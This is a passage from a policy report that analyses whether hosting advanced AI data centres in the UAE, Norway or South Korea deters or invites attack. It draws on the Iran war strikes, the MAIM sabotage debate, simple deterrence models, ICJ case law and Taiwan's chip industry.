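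Private companies have been more cautious. Pure DC, a British data centre developer, paused investment decisions on its expansion in Abu Dhabi and the rest of the Middle East, according to Responsible Statecraft. An article in Just Security estimated how the war would affect returns on a data centre in the UAE. It assumed a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the capital cost each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States.

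Soliman's argument applies better to the Emirati state than to its partners. He accepts that some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended. In July, satellite images suggested that construction of the campus was continuing. This supports his argument, but the UAE had strong reasons to continue whether or not it believed the Americans would defend the site.

One of Soliman's historical comparisons counts against the idea that compute brings protection. After President Nixon signalled in 1969 that he would withdraw some American troops from South Korea, its president, Park Chung-hee, expected less American protection and so began a state-led programme to build up heavy industry and arms production. If the UAE is following his example, its investment is a form of self-reliance.

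### Whether alignment drew the fire

Shortly before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin predicted in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that compute would bind Washington to the Gulf much more tightly than American policy acknowledged. They reasoned that American AI companies, running short of electricity and building permits at home, needed the Gulf's plentiful energy and capital, while Gulf states needed American chips to diversify their economies. They also warned that Iran or its allies might attack data centres as they had attacked oil installations, and said Washington should consider this before any war with Iran.

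The United States attacked Iran soon afterwards, and Gulf governments complained that nobody had consulted them. The exposure of their data centres did not stop Washington from starting the war. Yacoubian and Zabin may still be right that compute will keep the United States involved in the region, but an involved United States can start a war that leads to missile strikes on its hosts. Their argument also assumes that America needs Gulf compute, which was only beginning to be true in 2026. Much of the capacity did not exist yet, and customers could move ordinary cloud work elsewhere.

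Farsakh asks whether alignment caused the threat it was supposed to prevent. He notes that the UAE, which had the closest ties to Israel of any Gulf state, suffered more attacks than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance. But he also describes Iranian strikes that stopped gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the Qatari and Kuwaiti economies by as much as 14 per cent each, against about 5 per cent for the UAE. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz explains some of the projected losses, but distance from Israel did not protect Qatar. And since all these countries host American forces, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of hosting American compute.

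Responsible Statecraft, published by the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, blames Washington. It argues that the United States made G42 and Humain abandon Chinese suppliers as a test of loyalty, then used American cloud services for military work, so Iran came to see the region's data centres as part of the war effort. Gulf laws also required sensitive government data to stay inside the country, which kept some of it in the buildings under attack.

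Its most useful evidence is that Iran did not target Chinese data centres in the Gulf. They were on the same territory and within range of the same missiles, so Iran probably spared them because of who owned them. This doesn't prove that American military use drew the attacks, because Iran sells most of its oil to China and had good reason to leave Chinese property alone whatever it was used for. If so, an asset is protected when the rival has too much to lose by angering its owner. By March 2026 Iran had no comparable trade to lose by angering the United States.

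Soliman and his critics disagree less than they appear to. He recommends that Gulf states spread out and harden their data centres, and seek defence arrangements, with the United States or among themselves, that give the centres the same priority as energy facilities. These measures would be unnecessary if being American were enough for a campus to protect its host.

### Dispersal and burial

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, The Straits Times reported. Four of them said the 5 gigawatts would probably now be spread across a network of data centres around the country. Work on the first phase would continue at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. For the rest, Emirati officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The mountain sites would probably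 be in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Officials were also discussing interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They had begun their review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states.

G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" in line with the standards expected of critical infrastructure. This does not contradict the report, since the company could keep the first phase on schedule while the government redesigned the rest. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

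These measures would deter by denial, so they do not depend on whether the Americans respond. Soliman's figures show why the UAE might want them. By 6 May 2026 Iran had launched 5,208 drones, and defenders had stopped about 95 per cent of them, all but 253. He concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But if each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, 60 drones sent at one site have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. One hit would not disable a 26-square-kilometre campus, but buildings that share a substation can fail together. If the campus were split into ten separate sites, Iran would need about 60 drones for each to have the same chance of hitting it. The UAE would also have to divide its interceptors among the sites, unless it relied on concrete and rock to protect some of them.

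The redesign is some evidence that officials don't trust the American connection to keep Iran away, since they would have had less reason to consider any of this if they did. The evidence is weaker than it first seems, because states often protect things that they also expect to deter attack. The United States put its nuclear missiles in concrete silos during the Cold War without doubting its own threat to retaliate. But the silos supported that threat by protecting the missiles needed to carry it out, and burying a data centre does nothing similar. The Emiratis may also believe that the campus would deter Iran in peacetime but not during another war between Iran and the United States, and be preparing for such a war.

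Emirati officials thought another war was possible. Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the president, told a conference in Bahrain that the UAE did not want a new round of conflict but was "braced for worst" (Ghanem 2026, *UAE does not want new round of conflict*). He called on the Gulf states to rebuild confidence in their collective security.

Dispersal could also weaken any protection the campus offers. Washington might feel obliged to respond to the loss of a 5-gigawatt campus named after an American project, but it could more easily overlook damage to one of a dozen smaller sites. Iran would gain less from each strike but might also face less punishment.

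Air defences could make the campus more like a classic tripwire if American crews operated them beside the data centres, because an attack would then put American lives at risk. But the UAE already operates its own Patriot and THAAD missile defence batteries, and may prefer to use Emirati crews.

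## Advanced AI compute in a treaty ally

Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE had no mutual defence treaty with the United States when Iran fired at them. Norway has had one since 1949, through NATO, and South Korea has had one since the 1950s. Suppose an American company put its most advanced training cluster, the linked chips on which it develops its newest model, in one of these two countries, and a nuclear-armed rival wanted to stop the work. No government has faced this situation, so any judgement about whether the treaty would deter an attack has to rest on comparisons with other cases and on analysts' attempts to think it through.

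### Projects in Norway and South Korea

Neither country has such a cluster yet. The best-known Norwegian project is at Narvik, an Arctic port with plentiful hydropower. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a campus there with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and 230 megawatts of power, with perhaps another 290 megawatts later. OpenAI never signed a contract. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips at the site instead, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The rental begins in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* Google is building a larger, 840-megawatt campus near Skien in the south.

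The Korean projects are smaller. OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK after a meeting with President Lee Jae-myung in Seoul. Two 20-megawatt data centres were to follow, one in South Jeolla in the south-west and one in Pohang on the east coast, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. In February 2026 the science minister said construction would start in March, but SK Telecom told Reuters it was still reviewing the timing. South Jeolla also has a government project, a National AI Computing Center, which the province listed among its priorities in Smart City Korea's *Establishment of a performance-based mid- to long-term master plan* (2026).

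Together the two OpenAI sites would draw 40 megawatts. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College expect that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, 25 times as much. A company also has little reason to train its best model near its customers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that being close to users matters for inference (answering queries with a finished model) but much less for training. A shortage of electricity or building permits in the United States could still push training abroad.

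### Why a rival might want to stop it

The best-known argument that a rival would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had such AI might develop new weapons so fast that nobody could resist it, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Other governments could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would have reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this prospect could restrain every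 government, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the nuclear parallel. Anyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, so a rival would struggle to decide which step required it to act and might not recognise a decisive advance at all. Missiles might not stop the work, since the developer could rebuild or move the training to another site. The attacker would also risk war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack on American or allied infrastructure.

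The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the development of such systems, agrees that states will act against a rival's project but thinks that sabotage would only delay it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant but probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. It also cites tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted development, even with missile strikes. There were only a handful of games, but they suggest that a strike would gain a rival some months, after which it might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

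In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that critics have judged MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although it describes pre-emption. A government that sabotages a project it fears need not wait for an attack or prove who did what. They also name a trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human direction. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

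Much of this dispute is about whether threats of sabotage would stop governments from racing each other. A host is more concerned with whether anybody would carry out such a threat. The critics are less reassuring on this than they look, because if the patron ignored the threat and kept training, the rival would have to attack or back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Russia borders Norway, and the main base of its Northern Fleet is about 650 kilometres from Narvik. China is less than 600 kilometres from South Jeolla. During the Cold War, each side kept lists of the other's airfields and missile silos, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that military planners will come to target training clusters in the same way.

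### When a strike on the cluster alone would pay

The condition set out at the start of this report concerned an attack on the host, and included what the host was worth to the rival. A rival that only wants to stop a training run has no use for Narvik. It can fire a few missiles and leave the rest of Norway alone. Let d be the chance that the strike succeeds. As before, A is the added target value, q the response probability and C the harm that an armed response would do to the rival. A strike on the asset alone pays when

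d · A > q · C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival would gain 60 from destroying the cluster and lose 100 from an armed response. If the cluster is in the United States, the rival's chance of destroying it (d) is 0.5, because its missiles have to travel a long way, and it puts the chance of a response (q) at 0.9. Its expected gain is 30 and its expected loss is 90. If the cluster is in the ally, it is easier to reach, so d is 0.8. The rival puts q at only 0.4, because it doubts that Washington would risk American cities to retaliate for an attack on a building in another country. Its expected gain is then 48 and its expected loss 40, so the strike is worthwhile unless q rises to 0.48 or more.

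| Case | d | A | q | C | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 90 | No |
| In the ally | 0.8 | 60 | 0.4 | 100 | 48 | 40 | Yes |
| Ally, firmer promise | 0.8 | 60 | 0.5 | 100 | 48 | 50 | No |
| Ally, better defended | 0.6 | 60 | 0.4 | 100 | 36 | 40 | No |
| Ally, cluster easier to replace | 0.8 | 45 | 0.4 | 100 | 36 | 40 | No |
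| Ally, milder response | 0.8 | 60 | 0.4 | 70 | 48 | 28 | Yes |
| Ally, slight chance of a terrible war | 0.8 | 60 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 48 | 50 | No |
| At home, desperate rival | 0.5 | 200 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 90 | Yes |

With the original values of d, q and C, a strike on the home site is worthwhile for the rival only if A is above 180, while a strike on the ally is worthwhile if A is above 50. Moving the cluster abroad therefore puts it in danger if the prize is worth between 50 and 180 to the rival. Below that range the cluster is safe in either country, and above it the rival would gain from a strike on either site. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent domination in effect assume that A is very high, since a government that believed this would run almost any risk to prevent it. If a rival shares their view, even a site in Texas may not be safe. The choice of country matters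 most when the rival sees the cluster as a serious but survivable threat.

### Whose country the missile hits

A missile strike on Narvik would be an armed attack on Norway, whoever owned the chips, and the North Atlantic Treaty would oblige each ally to help with "such action as it deems necessary". South Korea's treaty would apply to Pohang or South Jeolla in the same way, and it leaves as much discretion over the response. This protection is the main legal advantage a treaty ally has over the UAE, and American ownership of the building adds little to it.

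In the *Oil Platforms* case, Iran challenged American attacks on its platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence, citing a series of Iranian attacks on American ships and aircraft. One of the ships, the *Texaco Caribbean*, was an American-owned tanker that struck a mine in August 1987. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that because the tanker was not flying the American flag, an attack on it, "whatever its ownership", was not in itself an attack on the United States. The ruling concerns ships and applies to buildings only by analogy, but an American company's data centre in South Korea is in much the same position as an American-owned tanker under a foreign flag. The court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough to justify self-defence. The United States would therefore have a stronger claim to self-defence if it owned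 the cluster itself and kept it inside an American base, though a rival would then also have a stronger case for calling the cluster a military target.

The United States could still fight on the host's behalf, but the ICJ requires that the state which regards itself as the victim ask for help. The host therefore has some influence over q. A Norwegian government with Russian forces across the border might prefer to leave a fire at a single building to the police and fire brigade, and a rival might count on that.

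Proof could be another obstacle. The judges found the American satellite images too unclear to show that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. They gave little weight to shipping publications that blamed Iran, because many reports can come from one source. They also reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship. A government whose drone hit a data centre could similarly claim that it had not aimed at it, as Iran might have done in the Gulf.

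Presidents seldom wait for a court ruling before using force, and this judgment came 16 years after the American attack on the first platforms. The law matters more for whether other allies would join in and how easily a reluctant president could justify doing nothing.

Washington could fill the gap by promising in advance to treat an attack on certain sites as an attack on itself, as it did for the reflagged tankers. It has no such policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, calls this a significant gap in American strategy and ranks filling it tenth in importance. It proposes a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter public statement that is deliberately less specific. Its sample responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which would put C far below the 100 in the example. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*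 also calls for an American policy to deter attacks on data centres. It notes that on 11 March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. That strike would make it harder for an American government to argue that such buildings are off limits.

A promise strong enough to raise q would risk entrapping the patron. A president who publicly named the Narvik cluster might have to choose between humiliation and war with a nuclear power over a company's computers. Schelling's warning about solemn resolutions for every small territory also applies, because a list of dozens of sites would persuade nobody that Washington would fight for each of them.

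### People at the site

Military officers in Lin-Greenberg's experiments chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, so American engineers at a data centre might raise q a little, and American soldiers might raise it more. The United States already has soldiers in South Korea, though most are far from the planned sites. The Marines have a small camp at Pohang, but the nearest large American base to the South Jeolla site is Kunsan, about 150 kilometres to the north. Norway has refused since 1949 to let allies keep permanent bases on its soil in peacetime, but a 2021 agreement lets American forces use several Norwegian sites, including Evenes air station near Narvik. A permanent American guard for a data centre would go well beyond that agreement, and Norwegian politicians would have to defend it to voters who may oppose both the guard and the data centre.

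Soldiers would also make the site a better target, because an attacker could describe it as a military installation. Any strike would be more likely to grow into a war. Those who favour the tripwire see that danger as its whole purpose, since it is meant to deter an attack, but the site's engineers and nearby residents might reasonably disagree.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: putting large AI data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people and be less likely to lead to general war. This makes sense for two great powers that expect to sabotage each other's projects and want to survive it. For a host that hopes to gain protection, a remote site is a disadvantage, because a strike that kills nobody is easier for the patron to overlook. However, the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target* observes that data centres usually stand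 near cities because they need good energy and water supplies, and that this puts the inhabitants at risk. Most of the people killed in a strike would then be the host's citizens, and their deaths would probably move Norwegian or Korean opinion more than American.

### Air defence

Commercial data centres are large and fragile, and have no air defences of their own. Dennis Murphy suggests in The Conversation that Iran may have hit the ones in the UAE simply because it could. Interceptors lower d, and in the example, if nothing else changed, a strike on the ally would no longer benefit the attacker once d fell below two-thirds.

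A nuclear-armed rival with a large missile force can respond to better air defences by firing more missiles. Suppose each missile has a 30 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, and one hit is enough. Three missiles then have a 66 per cent chance of success, just below the limit, and four have 76 per cent. If the defenders improve until only one missile in ten gets through, the rival needs eleven. A salvo of eleven missiles at Norwegian territory would look much more like the start of a war than a salvo of three, so good air defences may raise q as well as lower d. The effect on q may be the best argument for them, because the defenders would probably run out of interceptors first in a long exchange. Brookings considers reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defence costly, and doubts that they would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones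 or protect the power supply.

The calculation also assumes that the patron would respond to a failed strike as readily as to a successful one. The United States did not retaliate for Iran's largely intercepted attack on Al Udeid, which gives some reason to doubt this. If the patron responds only when the strike succeeds, d scales the rival's expected gain and loss equally and drops out of the condition. The rival then compares A with q · C, or 60 with 40, and has reason to attack however good the interceptors are, even if they would usually save the cluster.

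Hosting air defences can also provoke economic retaliation in peacetime. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American THAAD missile defence battery, China restricted group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese shops of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. A data centre would also have to compete for batteries with the many places that already want them. In 2025, for example, the United States sent Patriots from South Korea to Qatar.

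Hendrycks and Khoja also advise governments not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that if a state buries its clusters and refuses inspection, its rivals will take this as confirmation that it is seeking dominance and may consider harsher steps. They doubt that hardening will be practical soon, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily. If they are right about how rivals would react, heavy protection at Narvik would lower d but raise A, and Norway would be in most danger during construction, when the rival could still expect an attack to succeed.

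### Copies of the model and spare chips

A strike on a cluster may not destroy the model. Developers save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, during training. If they keep a copy in another country, they lose the work done since that copy was saved and the use of the chips. To continue at full speed, they also need enough chips elsewhere, which is far more expensive than storing a file.

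Suppose that each month of delay is worth 10 to the rival and that losing the cluster would set the developer back six months. This gives the A of 60 used above. If the company has spare chips at home and can recover in three months, A falls to 30, and the rival's expected gain from a strike in the ally falls from 48 to 24. The expected loss is still 40, so the strike is no longer worthwhile. However, the patron also has less reason to retaliate. If the rival thinks Washington is less likely to respond to a three-month delay and lowers its estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.2, its expected loss falls to 20 and the strike becomes worthwhile again. With the spare chips, the rival is deterred only if q stays above 0.24.

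Some RAND analysts would build policy around resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry able to absorb attacks, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The nuclear precedent is a good one for the patron. Submarine-based missiles made a surprise attack pointless because enough would survive to retaliate. Similarly, a rival has little to gain from attacking a developer that can lose any one site without much harm.

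Resilience removes much of the reason to bomb Narvik, and that protection is probably worth more to Norwegians than any tripwire. But it works by making the Norwegian cluster dispensable, so Norway cannot also expect Washington to fight for it. Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current model.

### Sabotage that nobody admits

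A rival could stop a training run more quietly than with a missile by bribing a technician, corrupting the software, cutting a power line or breaking into the cooling controls. Any of these might do less damage, but before responding the patron would have to work out whether there had been an attack and then who was behind it.

Suppose that sabotage delays the work by two months, worth 20 to the rival, and succeeds half the time, with only a 5 per cent chance that the patron identifies the culprit and responds with force. The rival expects to gain 10 and lose 5, a net gain of 5. It would still choose the missile strike in the original example, which has an expected net gain of 8. If a firmer American promise raises q for the missile strike to 0.5, the strike has an expected net loss of 2, and the rival turns to sabotage. The promise has prevented a missile strike on Norway, but the cluster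 is still under attack. East Germany made a similar choice in Berlin when it closed a border that no Western soldier was guarding. The rival can also repeat the sabotage, since each attempt is unlikely to bring a forceful response.

Vogt and Kollars expect Russia to find new ways to threaten data centres in northern Europe, particularly with attacks that fall short of war. Norway has already had a small attack of this kind, on a dam. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at the dam in Bremanger, on the west coast, and released water for about four hours. Nobody was hurt. Four months later the head of the Norwegian police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, and there was little public response beyond that. *AI Sovereignty* describes another method, in which a rival stirs up existing local anger about data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them. If a town refused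 a new power line as a result, the rival would have stopped the cluster without giving anyone grounds to retaliate.

A host has reason to be cautious about putting protection against sabotage above all else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop them could threaten only ballistic missile strikes, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Guards and good software might therefore lead a mildly worried rival to give up and a desperate one to use missiles. The condition above roughly separates the two cases, because a rival that cannot use sabotage will fire only if A is large enough for d · A to exceed q · C.

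### A war that starts somewhere else

The cluster would be in more danger if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan than in the case considered so far, where the rival chooses between peace and a single strike. As in the Gulf, the threat of an armed response could then no longer protect the site. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that a state at war might feel compelled to strike data centres far from the fighting to deprive its enemy of cloud services, which would spread the war to new countries.

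Norway has no obligation to fight for Taiwan, and South Korea has tried for years to avoid one. Hosting a cluster that the American armed forces relied on could draw either country into a war over Taiwan even if it had not chosen to fight. South Korea already runs this risk by hosting American bases, and a cluster would add to it. Much of the risk would be new to Norway, which is far from China, although Chinese missiles would have to cross Russia to reach it and sabotage is far more likely than a missile strike. A host could reduce the danger by keeping military work out of the cluster, but it would have to convince China that it had done so.

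### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's chip factories are the nearest existing example of an industrial asset that might oblige others to defend its host. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those in the clusters discussed here. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that these factories protect the island in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in a *Foreign Affairs* essay 20 years later. Supporters argue that the United States would have to fight for the island because it could not let China seize or destroy the factories. They add that China would suffer too, since its own industry buys Taiwanese chips. In the terms used above, the factories raise q, and they also raise C because the invasion itself would cause some of the harm to China, whatever Washington did.

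Brookings describes a similar effect as a risk for the United States. If training clusters that are slow to rebuild became concentrated abroad, the United States could end up with additional commitments to defend them. A host country may want the United States to depend on it in this way. Brookings calls the comparison with chipmaking imperfect and doubts that AI infrastructure will ever be as concentrated.

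Critics of the silicon shield note that China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and that the United States signed a treaty to defend the island in 1954, 33 years before the company's founding. The United States ended that treaty in 1980, as the Taiwanese chip industry was getting started, and has not restored it as the industry has grown. Since 1980 it has been deliberately ambiguous about whether it would defend Taiwan. Chinese leaders present unification as a national duty, so the loss of Taiwanese chips may not weigh heavily with them. American export controls also bar China from many of the most advanced chips made in Taiwan, which reduces what it would lose in a war.

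A more awkward objection is that the factories might not survive an American rescue. They depend on uninterrupted power, imported machines and materials, and thousands of engineers, so a war on the island could stop production whichever side won. An American president who cared only about chips might therefore prefer to press Taiwan into a settlement. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2021 that the United States and Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China would gain nothing by taking them. The plan would require Taiwan to be ready to destroy its most valuable industry, and it would give the United States one less reason to defend the island.

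The protection would also shrink as other countries built similar factories. TSMC has committed $165 billion to plants in Arizona, largely under American pressure. Each plant that opens makes the United States slightly less dependent on Taiwan, and some Taiwanese politicians have opposed the transfer for that reason.

A training cluster in Norway would deter attack less than TSMC's factories in Taiwan do, because it would be easier to replace. The factories rely on skills and suppliers that Taiwan built up over decades, and rivals with huge budgets have failed to match them. The cluster would hold imported chips and a model that could be copied, and its owner could replace both elsewhere within months if it had the money and could get the chips from Nvidia. Norway would contribute land, cold air and electricity, which other countries also offer. Norway could become hard to replace only if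 the United States ran badly short of power, and the US government would then have a strong reason to build more power stations.

Taiwan is also acquiring data centres, many in the south, away from Taipei. Vogt and Kollars note that most analysts expect an invasion to concentrate on the ports and the area around the capital. They suggest that China might instead see the new AI sites in the south as worth seizing and perhaps keeping intact. If so, the data centres would give China another reason to invade.
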